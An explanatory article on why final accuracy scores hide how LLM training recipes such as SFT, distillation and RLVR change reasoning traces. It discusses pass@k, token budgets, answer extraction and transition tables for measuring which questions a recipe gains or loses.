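# Why final accuracy hides what training recipes do to reasoning traces, and how to measure it

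## Training recipes and what an accuracy score averages over

A large language model writes text one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one and adds it to the text used to predict the next. Models built for mathematics, coding and science usually write out their working before answering. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and can run to thousands of tokens.

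Developers mostly compare ways of training a model to write useful traces by accuracy, the share of benchmark questions the trained model answers correctly. A training recipe is the data, objective and settings used to train a starting model further. The starting model is called the base model, even if it has already been trained to reason. Two recipes can bring the same base model to the same accuracy and still produce models that solve different questions, or that reach the same answers by reasoning of very different quality. This happens partly because of what each recipe trains on and partly because accuracy averages thousands of responses into one percentage.

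### Four recipes and the tokens they train

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer takes a question $x$ with a finished text $y$ and makes each token of that text more probable given the tokens before it. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, write the loss, averaged over the training texts, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

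where $\pi$ is the model's probability for the token at position $t$. Every token has its own target, and surprising tokens weigh most. A token to which the model already gave probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, while a token at 0.05 adds about 3. Nothing in the formula checks the answer, so if the text contains a mistake, the model learns to reproduce the mistake.

Distillation from a teacher's traces is SFT on text written by a stronger model, the teacher. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on sampled teacher text approximates matching the teacher's full probabilities. If the teacher would write "so" 60% of the time and "thus" 40%, any one trace contains only one of them, but many traces together contain both in roughly those proportions. The method is effective. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, Qwen3-8B-Base,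 an open model from Alibaba, reached 60% on a hard competition benchmark after training on another model's responses to 400,000 prompts. Its weakness is that the student, the model in training, only practises continuing text that the teacher wrote. At test time the student has to continue its own text, including early mistakes that the teacher would never have made, and the training data may contain nothing on how to recover from them.

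On-policy distillation removes that mismatch. The student writes the trace, and the teacher computes how probable each of the student's tokens would have been under its own predictions. The training signal at each token is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the student gave a token probability 0.8 and the teacher would have given it 0.02, the signal is about −3.7 and training lowers the token's probability. Where the two models agree, the signal is zero. Thinking Machines shows this on a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The heaviest penalties fell on tokens that began the phrases that led it to the wrong answer. The wrong final answer itself received no penalty, because it was entirely predictable from the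 text before it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no teacher. The model samples several responses to a question, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful responses more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Given $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, GRPO assigns response $i$ the advantage

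$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, with limits on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right, and rewards are 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. A false step in a right response therefore gets +1.73, and forty sound lines get −0.58 if a slip after them makes the answer wrong. If all 16 responses are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal.

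| Recipe | Who writes the trace | Signal | How it reaches the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A person or any other source | The next token of the text | A separate target for every token |
| Distillation from a teacher's traces | The teacher | The teacher's next token | A separate target for every token |
| On-policy distillation | The student | Teacher's log-probability minus student's | A separate value for every token |
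| RLVR with GRPO | The model in training | Right or wrong final answer, relative to the group | One value shared by every token |

Although tokens share a value, *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) finds that RLVR barely changes the model's predictions at most token positions. Real recipes also combine these methods in sequence. DeepSeek's final R1 model went through SFT on a few thousand examples, then RLVR, then more SFT, then a second round of reinforcement learning. The pairings in the table are partly convention. Zhao and colleagues treat who writes the text and how to compare the two models' probabilities as separate choices, and they test all four combinations.

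An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, using an outcome reward and an equally weighted reward for putting the trace between the right markers. It deliberately left the content of the reasoning unconstrained. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the follow-up model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the traces more readable but slightly lowered performance in its tests, so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have left the reward out.

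### The benchmarks and the models

AIME is the most common benchmark in this research. According to *TeamTR* (2026), each exam has 15 problems, lasts three hours and forbids calculators, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. There are two exams a year, so a year's set has 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points. MATH-500 is a 500-question subset of MATH, an older collection of competition problems, so each question is worth 0.2 points.

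Researchers who compare recipes mostly use open models of 0.1 to 32 billion parameters, because the measurements need either the model's token probabilities or many repeated training runs. Results from these small models do not show what the best current models can do. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tracks mathematical ability and has retired its competition benchmarks because of saturation and worries about leaked questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered 90.4% of the questions in MathArena's October 2026 set, which was drawn from new research papers. The 4-billion-parameter student model of Acikgoz and colleagues averages 43.8% after their best recipe, on tests that are mostly far easier. It is usually unknown whether a ranking of recipes at that size also holds for frontier models.

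### Pass@1 and pass@k

Because the software draws tokens at random, the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Write $p_q$ for the probability that a single response to question $q$ is correct. Pass@1 is the average of these probabilities over the $Q$ questions of a benchmark. Researchers estimate it by sampling $n$ responses per question and counting the correct ones, $c_q$:

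$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} p_q \approx \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \frac{c_q}{n}.$$

Papers report the same quantity under different names, and only the number of samples differs. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) reports avg@16, Acikgoz and colleagues report mean@4, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports pass@1 averaged over 8 generations.

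Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ responses is correct. All $k$ fail with probability $(1-p_q)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(1 - (1-p_q)^k\right).$$

Nobody knows $p_q$ exactly, and putting the observed fraction $c_q/n$ in its place gives an estimate that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, supplied the standard fix, which is to sample $n \geq k$ responses and compute

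$$1 - \binom{n-c_q}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

for each question. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ responses that contain no correct one. With 8 responses, 2 of them correct, and $k = 4$, there are 70 possible groups and 15 contain only failures, so the estimate is 78.6%. The shortcut would give 68.4%.

The estimate varies less when $n$ is well above $k$, and Chen and colleagues sampled 200 responses for $k$ up to 100. Many later papers sample fewer. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses 8 responses for $k$ up to 8. At $k = 8$, the formula only counts the questions with at least one correct response, and Chen and colleagues had warned that this version has high variance.

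Pass@k is easy to overinterpret. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of a user with an oracle that picks the best of $k$ attempts. One of their code-writing models solved 37.7% of problems with a single sample and 77.5% when any of 100 samples could count. When they submitted only the sample, out of the 100, with the highest average log-probability per token, the model solved 44.5%. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO* treats pass@k as a test of whether a correct reasoning path exists anywhere in the model's output distribution. That seems too strong, because pass@k checks only the answer, which a model can guess. On AIME, a blind guess from 0 to 999 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. This hardly matters at $k = 8$, but at $k = 1000$ blind guessing would produce at least one correct answer on about 63% of the questions.

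An invented example compares two recipes on a benchmark of four questions. Recipe A produces a model that always solves the first two questions and never solves the other two. Recipe B produces a model that solves each question half the time.

| | Chance of success on questions 1–4 | pass@1 | pass@8 | All 8 responses correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Recipe B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

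The last column shows a stricter measure, which *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) applies to very easy questions, where any failure is informative. B is the better recipe if a reliable checker is available and the model can retry, because it is then almost perfect, but without a checker A is better because it is at least dependable on half the questions.

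Recipes A and B are the two extremes for a score of 50%. For a fixed pass@1, pass@k is highest when success is spread evenly over the questions and lowest when each question is either always or never solved. Pass@2 equals $2\mu - \mu^2$ minus the variance of $p_q$ across questions, where $\mu$ is pass@1. Two recipes with equal pass@1 therefore differ in pass@2 by the difference in their variances of $p_q$. A recipe that always solved questions 3 and 4 and never solved 1 and 2 would still match A in every column of scores.

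Real recipes show milder versions of the same split. Zhao and colleagues distilled a 0.6-billion-parameter student using two ways of comparing its predictions to the teacher's. Average accuracy was 2.45 points higher with one of them, reverse KL, than with the other. But in the runs that trained on long responses, pass@k was lower on average with reverse KL, because the student's outputs had become less varied.

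### The score as a nested average

The figure that a paper finally reports is often an average of averages. For $B$ benchmarks, with $Q_b$ questions in benchmark $b$ and $n$ responses to each question,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{Q_b}\sum_{q=1}^{Q_b}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(y_{bqi}),$$

where $y_{bqi}$ is a response and $g$ is 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not.

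Most of the information is lost at $g$, which reduces several thousand tokens to a single bit. A correct proof and a lucky guess after a page of nonsense both score 1. A sound derivation with a copying error in the last line scores 0. A response that reaches the length limit before giving an answer typically scores 0 too, even if it would have gone on to answer correctly.

Averaging over the responses to one question loses no further information about correctness, because the number of correct responses captures all of it when the draws are independent. But the average doesn't show whether the correct responses share a method or whether the wrong ones agree on the same answer. Agreement among wrong answers matters in practice because voting among responses can only help if wrong answers vary more than right ones. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when DeepSeek replaced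 single responses with a vote among several.

Averaging over questions makes A and B indistinguishable because it discards how much the success probabilities vary and which questions they belong to.

An equal average over benchmarks gives more weight to each question in a smaller benchmark. Acikgoz and colleagues average seven benchmarks equally, including AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, so one AIME question counts as much as about 17 MATH-500 questions. Their 4-billion-parameter student scored 32.70% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 29.25% with a 32-billion-parameter one, with both scores also averaged over three training runs. The 3.45-point gap could come from about seven AIME questions going from never solved to always solved, from about 120 MATH-500 questions doing so, or from small changes across all the benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark by year can have the same effect. After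 removing questions that overlapped with training or validation data, *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* had 2 AIME questions left from 2022 and 30 from 2024, so an equal average over years would give each 2022 question 15 times the weight of a 2024 one.

### Why papers still report it

Accuracy is easy to compute. A program can compare two integers, whereas *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) had no simple way to automate the marking of each step in its models' solutions and relied on human labellers. Accuracy is also hard to dispute. *MAS-OPD* (2026) notes that AIME's integer answers leave no ambiguity once a program has extracted the answer from the response. In principle, accuracy is also comparable across laboratories, but published scores are not always calculated the same way. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement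 Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared published scores with its own standardised runs and found that some sources give pass@1 while others give averages over many samples under different settings, so part of the gap between two published numbers can come from how they were calculated.

The Qwen Pilot Team writes that most evaluations of reinforcement learning rest on accuracy, reward and response length, which give "only a high-level view" of improvement and little insight into how the model's behaviour changed. This is a fair criticism of accuracy as a diagnostic, but it doesn't challenge accuracy as a measure of performance. Tu and colleagues question that use too. They warn that scores based on answers alone can diverge from scores that also require a valid chain of reasoning, and that the choice between the two can reverse a conclusion about whether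 a recipe worked.

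## How token limits and answer grading affect the score

An accuracy score depends partly on the token limit and on how the grading program finds the answer in the model's output. A training recipe can raise the score by changing when the model stops or where it puts its answer, with little change in how well the model reasons.

A response that reaches the token limit, called the token budget, before giving an answer normally scores zero. RLVR pushes models to finish in time because training also caps response length. In the earlier example of 16 GRPO responses with 4 right, a response that hits the cap gets the same advantage of −0.58 as one that ends in a wrong answer. If many responses hit the cap, rewarded and unrewarded responses differ largely in whether they finished. *PAEC* (2026), a paper on a variant of RLVR, used a training cap of 3,072 tokens. About a tenth of responses hit the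 cap at the start, and fewer did as the model adapted.

The token budget can also change which model scores highest. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, ran four open models at seven budgets from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B came first with about 71%. On the questions that all four models finished, Qwen-3 32B came first with 86.7%, so GPT-OSS led overall because it finished more often. Scoring only finished responses overstates accuracy, though, because models tend to finish the questions that are easy for them.

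### Finishing, reliability and reach

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) splits the change in pass@1 between a base model and its RL-trained successor into three parts, called finishing, reliability and reach. Finishing comes from answering within the token budget more often, and reliability comes from being right more often once finished. Reach comes from problems that the base model finished every time but always got wrong.

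Leave reach aside at first. Let $f$ be the share of responses that finish within the budget and $r$ the share of finished responses that are right, so that pass@1 is $f \times r$. The change from base to RL model is then exactly $F + P$, where

$$F = (f_{\text{RL}} - f_{\text{base}})\, r_{\text{RL}}, \qquad P = f_{\text{base}}\,(r_{\text{RL}} - r_{\text{base}}).$$

$F$ is finishing and $P$ is reliability. In an invented example, three new recipes start from the same base model and all gain 15 points:

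| | Finished | Right once finished | pass@1 | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 50% | 30% | – | – |
| Recipe A | 90% | 50% | 45% | +15 | 0 |
| Recipe B | 60% | 75% | 45% | 0 | +15 |
| Recipe C | 75% | 60% | 45% | +9 | +6 |

Now suppose the evaluator raises the token limit until every response finishes, and the share of finished responses that are correct stays the same. The base model and recipe A both score 50%, so A's gain disappears. B scores 75%, which is a larger gain than before.

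Recipe C shows that the split between finishing and reliability depends partly on a convention. When both rates rise, their product includes a cross term that belongs to neither part alone, which for C is 15% × 10% = 1.5 points. The formulas count it under finishing. Counting it under reliability instead would make C's two parts 7.5 points each. Yang checked the alternatives, and the choice makes little difference when one part is much larger than the other.

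Reach needs several responses per problem. With $k$ responses each, let $U$ be the set of problems that the base leaves unsolved, meaning that all $k$ of its responses finish and none is right. Let $U'$ be the same set for the RL model. For $n$ problems in total,

$$\text{reach} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{q \in U} p_{\text{RL}}(q) - \sum_{q \in U'} p_{\text{base}}(q)\right),$$

where $p(q)$ is a model's pass@1 on problem $q$. The second sum is the mirror: what the base scores on problems that the RL model leaves unsolved.

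Without the mirror, two identical models would appear to have reach. Suppose both always finish and solve a certain kind of problem 10% of the time. The base misses such a problem in all eight tries with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%. The other model still scores 10% on the problems the base missed, so on a benchmark made up entirely of this kind of problem, it would seem to have gained about 4.3 points from problems beyond the base. The base likewise gains 4.3 points on problems the other model missed, and subtracting these leaves zero on average. To keep the total exact, $F$ and $P$ cover only the problems outside $U$, and the amount subtracted from reach is added back in $P$.

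### Results for 20 released models

Yang applied the split to 20 released RL models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained from models that already wrote long reasoning traces. The main tests were 300 physics problems and MATH-500, with 671 further physics problems and 276 recent competition problems as checks. Each model wrote eight responses per problem. Yang scored the responses at budgets of about 4k, 8k and 16k tokens, at the cap each recipe had used in training, and at the next budget above that cap.

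At the 4k and 8k token limits, finishing accounts for 82% of the change in score. This share uses the absolute values of the finishing and reliability terms, so it covers models that lost points as well as models that gained. It is 92% on MATH-500 and 71% on physics, where finished responses are more often wrong and reliability can therefore change more. The base models finished only 12–65% of their physics responses at these limits.

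At the recipes' own training caps the picture depends on the base. Four of the 20 recipes had caps that their base still often hit. The other sixteen trained at caps where the base already finished 93–100% of its physics responses, which left almost nothing to gain by finishing. Reliability rose in all sixteen and was the larger part of the change in fourteen. Four recipes show the range on physics, in percentage points:

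| Recipe | Budget | Finished, base → RL | Finishing | Reliability | Reach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 | 8k | 45% → 99% | +20.3 | −2.6 | 0 | +17.8 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek | 16k | 82% → 98% | +6.3 | +3.2 | −0.3 | +9.2 |
| AceReason-14B | 32k | 99% → 100% | +0.6 | +4.5 | +1.0 | +6.1 |
| Polaris-1.7B | 48k | 99% → 90% | −2.7 | +2.3 | +0.3 | 0 |

ProRL v2 has by far the largest accuracy gain of the four, and Polaris-1.7B has none. ProRL v2's gain comes entirely from finishing more often. Polaris-1.7B's finished answers are correct more often, but it runs over the 48k-token budget often enough to cancel that improvement. (Totals can be off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

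ProRL v2's negative reliability is partly an artefact. The problems a model newly finishes tend to be harder, so they lower its average among finished responses. Yang therefore computed matched reliability, using only problems that both models finished at least seven times out of eight. By that measure, ProRL v2 gained 2.3 points instead of losing 2.6. Matched reliability also rose in all sixteen recipes with high token limits, and the increase was statistically clear in twelve.

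The 20 recipes share seven base models, and eight start from the same one, so they are not independent tests. After accounting for this, Yang could no longer rank finishing and reliability across all 20 recipes at their caps, but reliability still led among the sixteen.

Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Yang examined physics problems that an RL model solved but its base got wrong in eight finished attempts. There were 121 such cases at the 16k limit across four of the bases. Given 56 more tries, the base solved 87 of them. Of the remaining 34, 22 were no longer exclusive wins when both models wrote new responses, 9 depended on the form of the answer, and 3 were genuine wins. Yang also read 23 more cases at the training caps and found 2 genuine wins, for a total of 5 out of 144.

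Yang also had language models compare 143 pairs of solutions, a correct one from the RL model and a failed one from its base, without telling them which was which. They reported a step found only in the RL model's solution 80 times and a step found only in the base's 71 times. Yang then checked a random sample of these claims by hand, also blind, and confirmed only 10 of 26 for the RL models and 9 of 19 for the bases. Nine of the ten confirmed RL steps appeared in other responses by the base. This is decent evidence that the RL models mostly use steps their bases already write, though the human check is small and a base that writes a step may still fail to carry it through.

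The 2.1-point ceiling depends on the strict definition of "unsolved". If the base model never solves a problem but leaves at least one of its eight responses unfinished, the RL model's success on that problem counts as finishing or reliability. These problems account for about a tenth of the gain for recipes with generous token limits and about a third for those with tight ones. Counting them as unsolved would raise ProRL v2's reach from about zero to 6.7 points. Eight responses per problem are too few to settle the long-running dispute over whether RL can teach a model to solve genuinely new problems.

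The results support comparing a recipe with its base at or above the recipe's training cap, and reporting the share of finished responses beside the accuracy. Recipes trained at long caps often learn to write longer traces, so a short token limit at test time lowers their scores. The two Polaris models and another recipe, QuestA, scored below their bases on physics at 16k tokens, but not at their own training caps.

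### Whether finishing in time is a skill

One objection is that finishing in time is part of reasoning well. On this view, a base model that fails to finish within 4k tokens may not know how to solve the problem, like a student who runs out of time on an exam because they didn't see the right approach quickly.

Yang tested that by giving the base model more tokens on problems where the RL model both finished more often and scored higher. Yang used half of the responses to pick these problems and the other half to score them.

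| Problems picked at | RL model at that budget | Base at that budget | Base at 64k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 68% | 44% | 80% |
| 8k | 65% | 38% | 59% |

With a higher token limit, the base model exceeded the RL model's score at 4k tokens, and it closed most of the gap at 8k. The base model could already solve most of these problems but needed more tokens.

A separate training run suggests the same conclusion. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics with a cap of about 12k tokens. Its score on unseen hard problems rose from 16% to 26%, and the share of responses it finished rose from 39% to 69%. Among finished responses, the share that were correct stayed at 38%. The trained model used words such as "wait" and "actually" half as often, so it saved some tokens by hesitating less. Yang suggests that finishing carries over to new problems because training rewards it on every problem,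 whereas learning the physics of one problem mostly helps with that problem.

Yang concedes that committing to the right approach is a skill, that finishing and knowledge are not fully separable, and that finishing is useful when the token budget is actually tight. Yang claims only that RL adds few steps that the base model does not already write, which seems reasonable. Recipe A's 15 points should count in full for someone who pays by the token, but not for someone who wants to know whether training improved the reasoning.

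### Shorter traces and earlier stopping

The same ambiguity affects popular charts that plot accuracy against the length of the finished trace. A model that keeps its accuracy with traces half as long appears to reason more efficiently, but as Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) point out in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, the chart doesn't show whether its reasoning gets to the answer sooner or merely stops sooner.

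Their alternative is to compare two runs on the same question after the same number of tokens. If a run is unfinished at that point, they cut it off, close its reasoning and take the answer option with the highest probability under the model. An unfinished trace therefore gets credit for partial reasoning, which can raise the score a lot. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% when stopped at 512 tokens and 70.8% at 2,048, against about 77% for complete traces.

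Carlon and colleagues studied prompts and effort settings, not training recipes, but the measurement would work for either. A prompt that announced a token limit shortened Qwen3-14B's typical traces by 12–17%. Accuracy at equal token counts barely changed, and not in a consistent direction. The traces were shorter mostly because the model stopped earlier.

A different instruction, to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer, did better. On MMLU-Pro it raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from runs that had already finished. But among pairs in which neither run had finished, the instructed runs were still 2.7 points more accurate, so the instruction had also changed the unfinished reasoning. By 2,048 tokens the overall gain was too small to be sure of.

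OpenAI's open gpt-oss models have built-in low, medium and high effort settings. When a low- or medium-effort run finished, its answer was 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than the answer from a high-effort run of the same length. This gap does not by itself show better reasoning, because at a fixed 512 tokens, most of the lower settings' lead came from questions they had finished while high effort was still working. Questions that neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points to the overall gap, and none of these differences was statistically clear. High effort could still be more accurate when allowed to finish.

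Lower-effort runs stopped early, and when they were wrong, they often put nearly all their probability on the wrong option, which accuracy doesn't show. They gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 21–36% of their completed answers, depending on the model, test and setting. Carlon and colleagues recommend separately reporting correct answers finished by the deadline, the answers of runs stopped at the deadline, the difference between runs that are both unfinished, and the probability given to the correct answer.

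### Finding the answer in the text

Before a program can grade a response, it has to find the answer. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Asked for a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After RL training, the model wrote the letter B inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that math datasets use to mark final answers. Both answers were correct, but a grader that checks only inside the box marks the base model wrong.

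Lyu scored the same stored responses to 500 questions with several extractors, the programs that pull out the answer. Only the extractor changed between rows:

| Extractor | Gain from RL, in points |
|---|---|
| Reads only the box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's own, which reads an explicitly stated answer in the box or the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math's, which also accepts letters elsewhere in the text | +1.0 |
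| OpenAI's simple-evals, which looks for a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

None of these can be taken as the true figure. Lyu's extractor missed some answers that the base model wrote on their own line, so 9.8 is too high. The simple-evals extractor searches for a format that the prompt didn't specify.

Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points with answer extractors copied from public code, but 4.0 points with Lyu's own extractor. In the pooled results, 82% of the apparent gain came from where the model wrote its answer. When language models read the responses in place of Lyu's extractor, that share was 77%.

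This result does not hold for every model or test. On a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe, only about 2% of the gain came from format, with a wide margin of error. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, both base and RL models boxed nearly all the answers that Lyu's extractor could read, so the problem almost disappeared. Lyu also chose the prompts and applied box-first extractors to tests that the extractors' developers don't use them for, so 82% does not estimate the error in any published score. Claims that RL on mathematics improves performance in other subjects are the most exposed to this problem. Of 17 such multiple-choice results in recent releases, 13 came from answers read out of generated text.

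The prompt matters for the same reason. When it asked for a boxed answer, base models boxed their answers more often, and the format share fell from 86% to 79%. In a pilot on one model pair, Lyu replaced the default system message (the standing instruction placed before the question), and the format share on one test fell from well over 80% to 31%.

Lyu proposes naming the extractor, reporting how often it finds an answer in the base model's responses, and scoring the stored responses again with a second extractor. None of these steps requires retraining. Rescoring would also be useful for Yang's reliability figures. In a sample of 40 problems on which the RL model was right more often, Yang found 12 where the two solutions differed only in the form of the answer or its grading. Regrading with a language model lowered measured reliability by only about 8%. Some of the apparent reliability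 therefore comes from the model learning which forms the grader accepts, though probably not most of it.

### Decoding settings and mismatched budgets

Decoding settings control how the software samples tokens. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely, and top-p limits sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared the evaluations behind published open reasoning models and found no common standard for either setting or for the evaluation software.

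These settings affect how many responses finish within the token budget. At temperature 0.6, Polaris-1.7B finished 90% of its physics responses and scored the same as its base model. At 1.4, the temperature its developers use, it finished 97% and scored 1.9 points higher than the base model, which Yang still ran at 0.6.

In a small GRPO experiment on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the same run could look like a success or a failure depending on how accuracy was measured. The run rewarded the model when the last number in its response was correct. When that same rule was used to grade randomly sampled responses, accuracy rose from 26.5% to 32.5%. When a language model graded responses built from the most probable token at each step, accuracy fell from 46% to 32%. The second measurement also reversed the ranking of the three recipes, moving a run that rewarded only answers inside special tags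 from last to first. The experiment used one random seed, and the second measurement covered just 50 questions, so the results don't establish which reward is best.

Differences of this kind affect published results. The standardised runs by Tu and colleagues used one grader, one family of prompts, matched token budgets and 32 responses per question. Open-RS3, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, had a published AIME 2024 score of 46.7% but scored 30.9% in the re-run. STILL-3 fell from 39.3% to 31.5%. Another model scored 6.4 points higher than its published result on AMC 2023, another competition set. Several settings changed at once, so it isn't clear which one caused the gaps.

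The number of attempts allowed per question also affects the score. Tu and colleagues criticise papers that give the RL model many attempts per question and its baseline one or a few, because part of the measured gain then comes from the extra attempts. They ask papers to give both models the same number of attempts, plot accuracy against that number, and use at least three random seeds.

Giving two models the same number of attempts does not ensure a fair comparison if the token limit truncates one more than the other. Some papers find that the RL model leads in pass@k at small $k$ and the base model overtakes it at large $k$. According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), most such crossovers seen at limits of 3k to 16k tokens are not statistically established, and unequal truncation strongly affects them but often goes unreported. With a 32k limit and 1,060 new competition problems,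 the crossover was real for two 1.5-billion-parameter models and absent for two 7-billion-parameter ones.

A model can also decline to answer a question, and training changes how often this happens. On a factual test, Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 questions unanswered, while a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1's traces left 102. On the questions both attempted, the instruct model was right 12.5% of the time and the distilled model 10.5%. If unanswered questions counted as wrong, each extra guess that happened to be right would raise the distilled model's score, and wrong guesses would not lower it.

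## Which questions a recipe gains and loses

Even with the token limit and the grader held fixed, a higher score doesn't show which questions improved. A recipe that gains 30 questions and loses 10 raises the score as much as one that gains 20 and loses none. A transition table distinguishes these cases by counting how many questions went from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong, between the base model and the trained one.

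### Building a transition table

The evaluator samples the base model and the trained model many times on every question, using the same prompt, token budget and answer extractor for both. This gives each question two success rates. The evaluator sorts the rates into a few bins and counts the questions in each combination of bins. In this invented example, each model wrote 64 responses to each of 100 questions. The rows show the base model's success rate and the columns show the trained model's.

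| Base model ↓ / trained model → | Never right | Right 1–48 times | Right 49–64 times | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never right | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Right 1–48 times | 9 | 16 | 25 | 50 |
| Right 49–64 times | 0 | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 24 | 23 | 53 | 100 |

The base model solved 80 questions at least once and the trained model solved 76. The cells show that this net loss of four came from losing nine questions and gaining five. Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the 25 questions that the base model sometimes solved and the trained model nearly always solved.

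The measured gains and losses depend heavily on how many responses each model gives per question. With one response per model, a question that both models solve half the time would appear to change in half of all tables, even if training had done nothing. The "never" bin is also only an estimate. If a model fails 16 times out of 16, its true success rate could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). After 256 failures out of 256, the limit is 1.2%. In small samples, the movements between bins also often repeat poorly when both models answer again.

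### RLVR and distillation on MATH-500

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, built tables of this kind for MATH-500 with 256 responses per question. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a public model that other researchers had trained from it by RLVR. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 74.2%, while pass@256 fell from 97.2% to 97.0%, a net loss of one question.

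The gains were concentrated in the middle of the difficulty range. The base model had answered 78 questions correctly between 65 and 128 times. After RLVR, 65 of these were in the top bin (more than 128 correct responses), and only one had moved down. Results were much worse on the hardest questions the base model could solve. Of the 18 it had answered correctly one to four times, 11 stayed in that bin, 4 moved up and 3 fell to zero. Since pass@256 fell by only one question, at least two previously unsolved questions must have become solvable.

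The 7,500 training questions show the same contrast. The success rate rose by 36.6 points for questions the base model had solved 65–128 times and by 24.7 points for those it had solved 17–64 times. It rose by about half a point for those solved four times or fewer.

Kim and colleagues conclude that RLVR improves accuracy on easier questions at the expense of the hardest ones. Their evidence that the hardest questions gain little is good, but their evidence of harm on MATH-500 is weaker, because a question that a model solves one to four times in 256 attempts will sometimes go unsolved in another 256 by chance. Even if training had changed nothing, two or three of the 18 such questions would probably have fallen to zero. The base model also received the bare question, while the RL model received a chat template. However, a pair of 3-billion-parameter models given identical prompts showed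 the same pattern, so the difference in prompts is unlikely to explain it.

The proposed mechanism is that GRPO gets no signal from a question when all the sampled responses fail. Suppose the model solves one question 1.6% of the time and another 37.5% of the time, and training samples eight responses to each. All eight fail 88% of the time on the harder question but only 2% of the time on the easier one. The easier questions therefore determine most updates, and nothing keeps the rare correct responses to harder questions from becoming rarer. Consistent with this, the model's final answers became less varied at every difficulty level, including on questions it almost never solved.

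Distillation had two quite different outcomes, depending on the data. The first student, DeepSeek's public 1.5-billion-parameter model, was trained on about 800,000 responses, mostly from DeepSeek-R1, and improved in every bin. Only 2 of the 18 hardest solvable questions fell to zero, and no question in the next bin up moved down. On AIME 2025 its pass@256 was 70.0%, against 56.7% for the base model, which scored no higher with 512 attempts.

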